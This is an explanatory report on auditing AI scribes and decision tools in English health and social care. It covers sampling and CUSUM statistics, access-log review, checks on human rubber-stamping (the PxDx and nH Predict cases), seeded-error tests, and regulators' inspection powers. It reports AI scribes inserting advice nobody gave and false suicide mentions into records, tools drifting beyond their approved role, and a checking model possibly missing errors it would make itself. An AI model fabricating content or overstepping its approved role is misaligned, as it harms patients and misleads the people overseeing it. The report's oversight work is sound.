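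A random sample of notes from the whole hospital can easily miss a change in one clinic. Suppose the hospital has 20 clinics that each write 200 notes a month. A doctor in one clinic shares a template that asks the scribe for recommendations, and 20% of that clinic's notes now contain advice nobody voiced. The rate across the hospital only roughly doubles, and an alert set at 9 such notes in the sample would go off in about one month in eight.

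If reviewers instead take 15 notes from every clinic, they still read 300, but they can also count each clinic separately. With a second alert at 3 notes in any one clinic, they would catch the change in 60% of months. The chance of a false alarm in any of the 20 clinics is a little under 1% a month. Someone does have to keep 20 tallies.

#### Practical limits

These figures assume that reviewers spot every faulty note. If they get tired and find only two-thirds, a true rate of 3% looks like 2%, and the chance of triggering an alert set at 9 faulty notes falls from 55% to 15%. Mixing in a few notes with known faults would show how many the reviewers miss.

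Reviewers also need recordings or transcripts to compare the notes with. If the supplier deletes these after a week, a reviewer who starts at the end of the month can't check most of that month's notes against what people said. NHS England advises buyers to find out how long a product keeps the audio, the transcripts and the final outputs for monitoring and audit. How often the hospital has to draw its sample depends on these retention periods.

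### Catching slow drift

A control chart tests each month separately, so it doesn't account for an excess that builds up over several months. When the average is three faulty notes a month, six in one month is unremarkable, but six every month for half a year is unusual.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this. The hospital keeps a running total, and each month adds the number of faulty notes and subtracts a fixed allowance. The total never goes below zero:

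new total = old total + faulty notes − 4, or zero if that is negative.

The allowance is 4 because it lies between the 3 notes expected at the normal rate and the 6 expected if the rate doubles. In normal months, the allowance subtracted is usually larger than the count, so the total stays near zero. If the rate rises, small excesses build up. The hospital investigates when the total reaches 8.

In this invented example, the rate climbs gradually from 1% to around 2%.

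| Month | Faulty notes in 300 | Running total | Average of the previous three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The ordinary alert, set at 9 faulty notes a month, never goes off because the worst month has only 7. The running total passes 8 in the ninth month.

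The running total performs modestly better than the alert at 9. If the rate suddenly doubles, the running total takes a little under five months on average to raise the alarm, while the alert at 9 takes six or seven. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, roughly one every 400 months. But if the rate suddenly triples, the alert at 9 is a little quicker. Both use the same 300 notes, so a hospital may as well run them together.

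#### Why the baseline should stay put

If the hospital compares each month's count with the average for the previous three months, as in the last column of the table, the count is never more than 2 above that average. By the ninth month the two are equal, so a rate twice the one the hospital approved looks normal.

Any monitoring software that learns what is normal from recent activity can miss slow growth in a tool's role, because the baseline rises with it. The software is good at noticing sudden changes, such as a new department appearing in the records. Resetting the alert level every January has the same effect as a moving baseline, except that the adjustment happens once a year in a larger step.

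The baseline should therefore come from the version and role that the hospital approved, and stay fixed until someone approves a different role. Sometimes there is a good reason to move it. For example, the intensive care unit in Bern stopped sending alerts from a patient's first hour, so counts from before and after that decision can't be compared directly. After a change like this, the hospital can start a new baseline from that date, record who agreed to it, and keep the old line on the chart so that later readers can see the total change since the beginning.

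A fixed baseline needs to be accurate. If reviewers find 3 faulty notes in their first sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. A hospital that set its baseline at 1% from this sample might spend years investigating false alarms or missing real problems. With 12 faulty notes in 1,200, the range narrows to 0.5% to 1.7%. NHS England lets pilots run for up to four months, and four monthly samples of 300 would provide those 1,200 notes before the hospital commits to a baseline.

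### What NHS England asks for

Version 3 of NHS England's guidance on scribes, published on 29 July 2026, makes organisations responsible for their own continuing quality checks. They should collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England expects them to audit clinical documentation, review incident reports, and watch whether any group of patients avoids the service because of the scribe. They also need a process for checking whether any change in functionality alters the product's status under device law.

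Independence is the most valuable of these requirements. A supplier's dashboard can show high accuracy because the supplier chose what counts as an error. If a hospital picks the notes itself and has its own staff read them, the supplier cannot influence the resulting figure, even if the transcripts still come from the supplier's computers.

The guidance calls for "ongoing" audits and "regular" monitoring but doesn't specify how many notes to read, how often, or what result should prompt an investigation. A hospital could reasonably claim to comply by reading ten notes a quarter. But if 3% of notes contained advice that was never spoken, a sample of ten would include no such notes about 74% of the time.

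A GP practice that writes 60 notes a week cannot use the same sample size as a large hospital, which is one reason to leave the numbers open. NHS England could still ask each organisation to write down its own sample size, timetable and alert level before it starts. Otherwise an organisation can easily decide, after seeing the results, that they are nothing to worry about.

The duty to review changes also covers only what the product can do and whether that affects its regulatory status. If students start using the scribe, or a funding panel starts relying on its summaries, the functionality is the same, so the duty doesn't require a review. The guidance doesn't require a baseline either, so an organisation could study every update carefully and still not know how much the tool's use had changed since approval.

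It also relies on the manufacturer to maintain the product's performance through post-market surveillance, but device law doesn't require that surveillance for scribes that only summarise. For those scribes, the hospital's own reading of the records may be the main check on quality after purchase.

### Letting software read the log

It is feasible to read 300 notes a month, but not a large hospital's access log, which can grow by several million entries a week. Hospitals have used software for years to narrow down the entries, mostly to catch snooping. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a program that combines personnel data with record activity to pick out staff who may have looked up a co-worker, relative, neighbour or well-known patient.

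Rules like these produce a lot of flags. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) analysed 8 million accesses from one week and found that certain high-risk flags came up more often than theory predicted. Five simple clinical reasons could explain only 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses. Staff have many other reasons to open a record, so the rest were not necessarily snooping, but somebody would have to check them.

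A narrower rule can flag few enough cases for a small team to handle. At the US medical centre in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, the monitoring system flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018, or about two a day. For the study, about half received an email the same night saying that the system had found no known work-related purpose for their access.

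#### Looking for a reason

An access log records who opened a file but not why. Dean (2026) reported in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* that at least five staff at a Bristol hospital trust may have opened the records of Oliver McGowan after he died in 2016. The trust has contacted former employees to ask why they did so. Few people could reliably remember why they opened a particular record several years ago.

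*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that tries to work out why each record was opened. It searches the hospital's other data for a chain connecting the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he looked at her file, and if Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, it also explains why Nick looked. The software sets aside every access it can explain and leaves the rest for a person to review.

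One study tried to explain each access in a week's log from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff. A few simple reasons explained 90% of them, but one of those reasons, that the same person had opened the same record before, accounted for most of the log. When someone opened a patient's record for the first time, appointments, visits and documents explained the access in only about 11% of cases, because hospitals book appointments with doctors and don't list the nurses who help them.

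Fabbri and LeFevre therefore had the software infer which staff work together from the patient records they open. It learned these groups from six days of the log, then explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day. With laboratory, medication and radiology data added, it explained about 73% of first accesses.

Even with 94% of accesses explained, more than 38,000 would remain unexplained on an average day at Michigan. Counting repeat visits as explained is also risky, because an intruder's first access to a file would then explain every later one. The person using the Memorial login came back every day for a year.

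Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the software would explain an access that had no reason by mixing the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, which paired staff and patients at random. The extra data gave the software more ways to connect people, but at one level of grouping it cut the share of explained accesses that were real from about 93% to 66%. Real snooping would probably be harder to catch than the random accesses, because snoopers look up people they know. A nurse who reads a colleague's file may well work with the colleague's doctor, and the software could use that link to explain the access.

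The method could be adapted to look for role expansion, but the reasons it accepts would have to come from the role statement. The original software would treat a scribe's access to a patient's old notes as explained if the patient had an appointment that day, even if the hospital had barred the scribe from old notes. For the council's scribe, every run should connect to a booked assessment visit, an adult client and a trained social worker. The software would then list the runs that lack at least one of these connections, such as a recording made during a staff supervision meeting.

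This check would predictably flag some legitimate work. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a nursing team that helps with drips all over the hospital. A duty social worker who covers for absent colleagues would look equally suspicious.

#### Having a language model read every note

Ordinary software can check connections between records, but recognising advice in a note that nobody spoke aloud takes something like a language model. A hospital could have one compare all 4,000 notes with their transcripts. The model would make mistakes, and it's worth working out how much they matter.

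Suppose the model catches 90% of the notes with unvoiced advice and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a normal month, it correctly flags 36 of the 40 faulty notes and wrongly flags 198 of the other 3,960. Only about 15% of its 234 flags are correct, and a doctor who had to check them would soon lose patience.

The total number of flags is a good signal of change even if the model is often wrong about single notes, provided that it makes mistakes at a steady rate. If the true rate rises to 3%, the model flags about 302 notes. With the alert set at 279, three standard deviations above the normal total, one month's flags would trigger it about 92% of the time, compared with 55% for people reading 300 notes.

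That condition may not hold. If a new note template raises the checking model's false-flag rate from 5% to 6.7%, the total rises to about 300 although the scribe's behaviour hasn't changed. An update to the checking model could also reduce its flags and hide a real change. The hospital should keep the model's version and instructions fixed, and have people check some flagged and unflagged notes every month. Ideally, the checking model should also be different from the one inside the scribe, since a model may not flag advice that it would have added itself.

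The 90% and 5% figures are invented. A hospital can find its own rates by having people read several hundred notes without seeing the flags, then comparing their judgements with the model's. The checking model is itself an AI tool that reads intimate conversations, so it needs a role statement and an event log too.

#### Nobody has tested these alarms on role expansion

There is little evidence on automated log review, even for detecting snooping. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, which covers software that learns normal access patterns and flags departures from them, notes that researchers rarely test such methods on real audit logs. They have also paid little attention to practical tasks such as setting a baseline for each job or adjusting alert levels to limit false alarms.

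None of these studies measured how well a log shows that a tool has outgrown its role. One stated aim of the MHRA's February 2026 workshop was to find practical early signals that a product is expanding beyond its scope. Participants made sensible suggestions, but the published account gives no detection rates for any of them.

A care organisation can roughly test its own log reviews by having someone outside the review team add a dozen invented entries to a copy of the month's log. One might show a run under a student's account, another a recording of a 15-year-old, and several could be notes with a recommendation in the fourth paragraph. The reviewers know this happens a few times a year but not when. If they find the student's run but miss the recommendations, they need to spend less time on account lists and more on reading notes.

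## Checking whether staff really review the output

A hospital that checks 300 of the 4,000 notes its AI scribe drafts each month relies on doctors to catch the mistakes in the other 3,700 before signing them. If the doctors stop reading the notes before they sign, the scribe's unreviewed drafts become the final record, even though its software hasn't changed.

### How advice turns into a decision

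Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious mistake in 2% of its notes, and a GP signs 30 notes a day. A 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read, so reading all 30 takes 50 minutes. On average, she finds one serious mistake in every 50 notes, or about 83 minutes of reading. In the first month she reads everything. By the fourth she has learned that the notes are nearly always fine, and when the surgery runs late she signs a few after only glancing at them. She doesn't hear of any harm, because any mistakes she misses are in records that nobody may open for months.

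Going back to careful reading then gets harder. If the practice bought the scribe to save each doctor an hour a day and has already filled that hour with appointments, doctors no longer have the 50 minutes to spare. Disagreeing can also take more effort than agreeing, for instance when a nurse can accept a risk score with one click but has to type a reason for rejecting it. Once the nurse stops forming her own view, the score in effect determines the decision, although nobody approved it for that use.

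Counting signatures won't show whether staff are reviewing notes less carefully over time. A logged approval proves only that someone pressed the button, and if the records system only files signed notes, every filed note will have a signature in both the first month and the fourth.

### Four measures and how they mislead

Logs can supply better evidence than signatures, but each measure can look healthy when nobody is checking, or alarming when the checking is sound.

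| Measure | What it counts | Looks healthy, but nobody is checking | Looks alarming, but the checking is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of outputs that staff reject or change | Staff fix commas and leave the facts alone | The tool is rarely wrong |
| Edit distance | Fewest words added, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the signed note | Someone rewrites a paragraph in her own style | The one correction needed was a single word |
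| Time from opening to approval | Seconds between opening the draft and signing it | The draft stayed open during a phone call | She read it earlier and came back to sign |
| Agreement by reviewer | Share of cases in which each person goes along with the tool | The whole team has stopped checking, so nobody stands out | One person gets the simple cases |

Edit distance is the easiest measure to misread. If a 400-word note says that a man "does not need help on the stairs" and the social worker deletes "not", the edit distance is one word, or 0.25% of the note. A colleague who changes 40 words to suit her style scores 10%, but may have missed a wrong dose. Sorting the edits by kind is more useful. Changes to names, numbers, drugs, negatives and statements about risk suggest that someone compared the text with what happened. The council also needs to know where staff edit. If they correct the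 draft only after copying it into the case system, the scribe's log will show no edits.

Comparing reviewers can identify someone who may be accepting the output without checking it. Suppose nurses on a ward reject a falls score in 5% of cases, but one nurse has accepted it 200 times in a row. If she disagreed as often as her colleagues, on similar patients, the chance of 200 acceptances in a row would be less than 1 in 25,000. She may simply look after patients whose risk is obvious, so her manager should look at her cases before drawing a conclusion. If all the nurses become less careful together, comparing them with each other won't reveal it, and the ward will need to compare its current rejection rate with the rate from the month it approved the tool.

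#### Six seconds and three minutes

Adults typically read about 240 words a minute. A 400-word note therefore takes

400 ÷ 240 = 1.67 minutes, or about 100 seconds.

A social worker who approves a 400-word note 6 seconds after opening it has had time to read only about 24 words. But she might have read the note earlier and reopened it to sign, so the log should record the total time she had it open across all viewings.

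If a staff member approves an AI scribe's note after 3 minutes, she had time to read every word, but she may have been doing something else. Even reading the whole note may not be a real check, because she has to compare it with what she remembers of a 53-minute visit. If she signs the note three days after it was drafted, she can read it carefully and still not notice that a sentence is missing, so the delay between visit and signature is worth logging.

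Short approval times are much stronger evidence that staff didn't read a note than long times are that they did. A council could count the notes that staff approved faster than 600 words a minute, which for a 400-word note means under 40 seconds. This threshold allows for quick readers and adjusts for the length of the text, since 6 seconds is plenty for a 20-word alert. The log has to record seconds, because 6 seconds and 50 seconds can look the same in a log that records only minutes. Setting staff a minimum time would be a mistake, because it would teach them to leave the note open without reading it.

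### Cigna's PxDx

Review times became central to a US dispute over PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that the health insurer Cigna uses when deciding payment claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Courthouse News Service recounts that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

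At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials take 20 hours and 300,000 take 100 hours. However much the times varied, if a real review takes two minutes, the doctors could have given one to at most 1% of the cases, even if they spent no time on the rest. Signing denials in batches would produce an average this low, and the patients who sued Cigna allege that its doctors denied hundreds or thousands of claims at a time without opening the files.

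Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". What the doctors did matters more than the label, because if nobody examines the result, a simple lookup table can make the decision as completely as a neural network.

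Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise, since the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used the system. The judge disagreed in March 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling settles little about what Cigna's doctors did.

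The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. A denial can be correct even if no doctor looked at it. The lawsuit now depends on who made the decisions.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx after a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that there were none for these three. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence, so the judge accepted that PxDx had played no part in their cases. Another plaintiff had received a letter in 2016 mentioning PxDx, but says he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna used it. Patients have little hope of challenging a denial approved without review if only the insurer knows which cases went through the tool.

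The case is still open and has two named plaintiffs. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. A parallel lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

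### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Staff may also go along with a tool because their employer expects them to, as is alleged of staff using nH Predict. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020. naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance for older people. nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing home.

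An algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. The health news site STAT reported her case in a 2023 series, described on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, but STAT also found that UnitedHealth had pressured employees to use the algorithm's predictions and deny payment for longer stays, according to Healthcare Dive. The Hospitalist reports that a subsequent lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. If it did, a low override rate would reflect the threat of discipline more than the accuracy of the tool.

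#### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The rate for nursing homes alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth handled those requests.

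The timing is suggestive, but these figures cover requests for admission, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when insurers stop paying for a stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission, and that a January 2022 presentation was wrong if it implied otherwise. The presentation had described a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. The investigators found the denial rates troubling whether software or people had produced them.

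Minutes from 2021 describe tests of another UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Cases moved faster and denials rose. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence overlooked by the original reviewers. That may be right, but the same results would appear if the tool had pushed hurried reviewers towards refusal. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the extra denials without the tool to find out which had happened.

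#### The company's account and the court case

UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. According to the company, only the roughly 122 medical directors, all of them physicians, can deny care, and they judge each case individually without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the predictions to plan for discharge and to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final decision on the date.

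Even if all of this is accurate, the tool could have considerable influence. Suppose coordinators usually schedule the review for the predicted last day. The doctor then decides independently, but the prediction has helped determine which patient she reviews and when. Her log entry would show only a physician's judgement. An investigator would have to compare predicted discharge dates with review dates, then see whether denials cluster just after the predicted dates. Good predictions would also produce some clustering, so the investigator would need to check how the denied patients progressed afterwards.

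In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether the company kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, which should help to show whether they were free to disagree. It leaves for later whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, which UnitedHealth denies. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a late defence.

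### What social workers think checking means

Even without pressure from an employer, two people can sign the same statement and mean different things by it. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI scribes, from 17 councils, for *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. It also interviewed senior staff who buy or evaluate the tools. The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care.

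The social workers assumed full responsibility for what the AI scribes produced. But they differed significantly on how reliable the tools were and what having a "human in the loop" involves, according to the findings quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. They also had no consensus on when it was appropriate to use a scribe. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute found current approaches to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch".

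A social worker who thinks the AI scribe is nearly always right may check a note much less before signing it than a sceptic would, although both accept the blame if the note is wrong. The council can narrow this difference by writing down what review requires. It might ask the social worker to read the whole note and to play back the recording for anything about medication, risk or mental capacity. If the scribe logs which passages she replayed, the council also gets better evidence of review than a click.

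CARE also describes AI scribes adding false mentions of suicidal thoughts to official records. A social worker who had just spent an hour with a client would hardly overlook an invented reference to suicide if she read it. When such an obvious mistake remains in a signed record, the most likely explanation is that nobody read the sentence. Councils could count these mistakes separately, because even a careful reader can miss subtler ones.

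For this study, the researchers grouped 39 people's accounts into themes. This is a good way to discover kinds of error and habits of checking, but it can't show how often they occur, such as a scribe's error rate or the share of notes that go unread. Parker (2026), writing for the Institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, calls for robust testing, regulation and guidance, and says that AI scribes could give social workers considerably more time with the people they help.

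### When a low override rate is good news

Supporters of a tool can reasonably reply that staff rarely correct it because it is rarely wrong. A low override rate is exactly what a good tool should produce. If staff only make corrections that are needed, the rate is

override rate = share of drafts with a mistake × share of those mistakes that staff catch.

Many pairs of numbers give the same answer. In this invented example, staff correct 20 of 1,000 drafts on each of two wards.

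| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious mistake | 22 | 120 |
| Drafts that staff correct | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 91% | 17% |
| Faulty notes signed | 2 | 100 |

The log looks the same for both wards, but someone could distinguish them in an afternoon by checking 50 signed notes from each against the recordings. If the notes are chosen at random, as for the monthly sample, the checker should expect to find about 5 faulty ones from Ward B. The chance of finding none is about 0.5% for Ward B and about 90% for Ward A.

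The change log helps to explain a fall in the override rate. If social workers used to edit 60% of drafts and now edit 12%, but the supplier has not changed the model, instructions or settings, the scribe hasn't improved. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as clients' circumstances becoming simpler or staff learning to speak more clearly for the microphone. Both are easier to check than a general claim that the product has got better.

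Staff who are really checking should also disagree with the tool more often where it is less accurate. New York's missed-appointment model badly underestimated the risk for evening clinics. If schedulers overrode it no more often for evening clinics than for midday ones, that would suggest they were following the score, or at least that nobody had told them about the weakness.

A hospital can measure how much a risk score influences nurses. In a random 5% of cases, the software asks the nurse for her own judgement before showing her the score. Suppose nurses agree with the score 78% of the time when they judge first, and 97% when they see it first. The gap of 19 percentage points estimates how much the score changes their judgements. This influence isn't necessarily bad, because the score may be right more often than the nurses. Patients' later outcomes would help to show whether it is. The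 method suits routine assessments, where a short delay does no harm, but would be dangerous for intensive care alarms.

Outside evidence also helps. Researchers at the University of Oxford plan to compare notes written by GPs with notes generated by AI scribes, which would provide evidence about the scribes that doesn't depend on whether anybody edits their notes. For insurance decisions, appeals offer a partial check. The US health department's inspector general found high overturn rates at some Medicare Advantage insurers, Healthcare Dive reports. But according to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do may well have stronger cases than those who don't.

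### Planting mistakes on purpose

A more direct test is to insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security software does something similar. It adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real suitcase, then shows the screener whether they spotted it.

A council could plant several kinds of mistake in its scribe's drafts:

- a reversed fact, such as "can manage the stairs";
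- a detail that belongs to another client;
- a recommendation that nobody made;
- an omission, such as a fall that the client mentioned but the draft leaves out.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the reader has to remember what the note leaves out. Recommendations that nobody made are the most relevant to whether the scribe's role is expanding. If social workers correct wrong facts but leave invented advice in place, they are checking the scribe's output only as a record, although it has begun to include advice.

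Small tests give only rough answers. If staff catch 13 of 20 planted mistakes, the observed rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. With 130 out of 200, the range narrows to between 58% and 71%. Twenty mistakes spread across a team can show that review is unreliable, but not which member is careless. The hospital can combine the result with its scribe's error rate to estimate how many faulty notes are signed. If 2% of drafts contain a serious mistake and staff catch 65% of those mistakes, 0.7% of signed notes are faulty, or 28 of the 4,000 each month. This assumes the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

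Planting mistakes to test staff is ethically difficult because a mistake they miss could reach a real person's record. A nurse might act on a false allergy before anyone removes it, and neither the nurse nor the patient would have agreed to the test. Testing can also damage trust. Staff who discover that their managers have secretly falsified notes may blame real errors on the test.

It is therefore best to start with closed cases or staged visits, away from live care. People concentrate harder when they know it's an exercise, so the results are likely to overstate how carefully they normally review. Organisations that also want to test live drafts should tell staff and patients' representatives that the programme exists, use it to assess the process instead of disciplining individuals, and plant mistakes only in harmless details, such as the colour of a front door. When someone presses "approve",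 the software should reveal the planted mistake and refuse to file the note until it has been removed. No other member of staff should be able to open the draft before then.

Planting a harmless error, such as a wrong door colour, can show whether a staff member read the sentence, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong dose. Nobody should plant a wrong dose, a false allergy or an invented suicide risk in a live record, however good the safeguards, so staged cases are the only acceptable way to test for the mistakes that matter most. Nobody should suppress a real alarm to see whether the night staff notice, either.

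## Obtaining the right to inspect

A council that stages a visit with actors has to run the recording through the same version of the scribe that its social workers use. It then needs the log of the test, and perhaps the supplier's explanation of why the scribe produced that draft. No general law in England entitles the council to all of this. It has the rights it negotiated and a few more under data protection law. Beyond those, it can only hope that a regulator with stronger powers will get involved.

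The table uses English bodies, except for insurance, where the example is California.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can reach | What triggers it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device regulator (MHRA) | UK medical device regulations | The supplier's technical documents and safety reports, and the product itself for testing | An incident, a complaint or planned surveillance | No power over tools that are not devices, such as summarising scribes |
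| Care regulator (CQC) | Health and Social Care Act 2008 | The care organisation's premises, records and staff | A planned assessment or a concern | The supplier's own systems are mostly out of reach |
| Data protection authority (ICO) | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Documents, logs and live processing of personal data, at the care organisation or the supplier | A complaint, a breach or the ICO's own audit | Checks whether the use of data is lawful, not whether a falls score works |
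| Insurance regulator (California) | SB 1120 | The tool and the insurer's written policies | A periodic survey or an audit | Covers only insurers' decisions, and is vague about source code and testing |
| Care organisation as customer | The contract, plus an audit right in UK GDPR | Whatever the contract names, which can include logs and live testing but seldom source code | Whatever the contract names | Small buyers usually have to accept standard terms |
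| Patient or client | UK GDPR | A copy of their own data, but no source code or testing | A request | The supplier may already have deleted the transcript |
| Court | Rules on disclosing evidence | Any relevant document or log, and sometimes source code or tests by an expert | A lawsuit | Slow and expensive |

The ICO may be more useful against role expansion than it looks. It can require a supplier that handles data for a care organisation to let ICO staff onto the premises and watch the processing. If an AI scribe starts reading old case notes, or a funding panel starts using transcripts that clients agreed to for another purpose, the ICO has grounds to ask about it even when the product is not a medical device. However, the ICO supervises the whole economy, which may limit the attention it can give to care.

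### What a CQC inspector could ask for

According to its May 2026 position, CQC judges whether a provider's use of technology meets the regulations it already enforces, and does not assess or approve specific technologies. Regulation 12 requires safe care and treatment, and CQC gives AI as an example of equipment that has to be safe. Regulation 17 requires good governance, which CQC takes to include managing risks and monitoring outputs. Using AI does not in itself raise or lower a provider's rating.

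In a care home with fall sensors, an inspector could reasonably ask for:

- the home's statement of what the sensors are approved to do, and its data protection impact assessment;
- last month's alerts, next to the night staff's own book of falls and visits;
- the software version now running, and the date of the last update;
- a night worker's account of what she does when the alarm goes off, and when it doesn't.

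The 2008 Act gives CQC enough power to inspect. Inspectors may enter the premises, copy records, require computer records in a readable form and interview staff in private. CQC can also require information, documents and explanations, and obstructing an inspector is an offence. Under Regulation 17, CQC can ask a provider for a written report, due within 28 days, on how the provider monitors quality and risk. A home would struggle to write that report if it had never compared its alerts with residents' falls.

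Under the Act, these powers apply mainly to care providers, NHS bodies and councils, so an inspector would normally have to get the supplier's logs through the care home. If the home's contract gives it no right to the logs, it may have nothing to hand over. The inspector could still find that the home is failing to monitor its equipment, which would put pressure on the home to renegotiate the contract.

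It is unclear whether inspectors will ask. CQC is still working out what providers' use of AI means for its assessments, and says it may develop AI guidance for particular sectors. An inspector who also has to cover medicines, staffing and food in one day may spend only ten minutes on the sensors.

### The AI Act's powers, and when they start

The EU's AI Act specifies who may see what in more detail than English law does. Most of its inspection powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the separate chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties for them.

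| Who | What they can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Information and on-site inspections, for systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them | In force |
| National market surveillance authorities | The supplier's documentation and its training, validation and test data | In force on paper, but only for high-risk systems |
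| The same authorities | Source code, on two conditions | In force on paper, but only for high-risk systems |
| The same authorities | The system's event logs | Starts with the high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Documentation, and a test of the system if the documents are not enough | In force on paper, but only for high-risk systems |
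| The person affected | An explanation of the tool's part in a decision | In force on paper, but only for certain high-risk systems |

Under the current dates, an authority has the power to access the files of a high-risk system before any system legally counts as high-risk. In practice, a hospital or patient who wants to rely on these powers will have to wait until the high-risk classification takes effect.

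The AI Office now has powers, but they are narrow. Cuatrecasas explains that its exclusive role covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the system and the model. That role excludes systems related to products under EU product safety law, such as medical devices. It would not normally cover a small company that builds a scribe on someone else's model.

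Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the supplier's data and documents have failed to show whether it does. This order is sensible because an inspector can learn little about what a language model will write from the code around it, and would usually learn more from an afternoon of staged conversations.

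People have a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and an organisation based it on a tool in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public services. The organisation must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. A person refused home care could therefore ask for an explanation, but a hospital patient whose deterioration score stayed low as she got worse could not, at least under this article.

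### California's SB 1120 and similar laws

US states have gone furthest in granting inspection rights where AI helps insurers decide whether to pay for care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers health plans that use AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The plan must ensure that the tool is "open to inspection for audit or compliance reviews" by two state departments, even if a contractor runs it.

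The state's managed care department must review compliance during its periodic on-site survey of each plan, and discuss it in the survey report. The department can impose a penalty for each failure. The plan's written policies must also describe how it uses and oversees the tool, and anyone can ask for a copy, so a patient or journalist can compare the policies with what the plan does.

The law does not specify whether "open to inspection" includes source code or running test cases. It also does not require the plan to log each run or keep old versions, so an inspector in 2027 might see a tool that works well but learn nothing about how it handled a patient's case in 2025. The law forbids the tool to replace a clinician's decision, but it does not require records of review times and overrides, which an inspector would need to check compliance.

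| State | Year enacted | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | 2024 | Tool open to inspection, with a review at each periodic survey |
| Maryland (HB 820) | 2025 | Tool open to inspection and audit |
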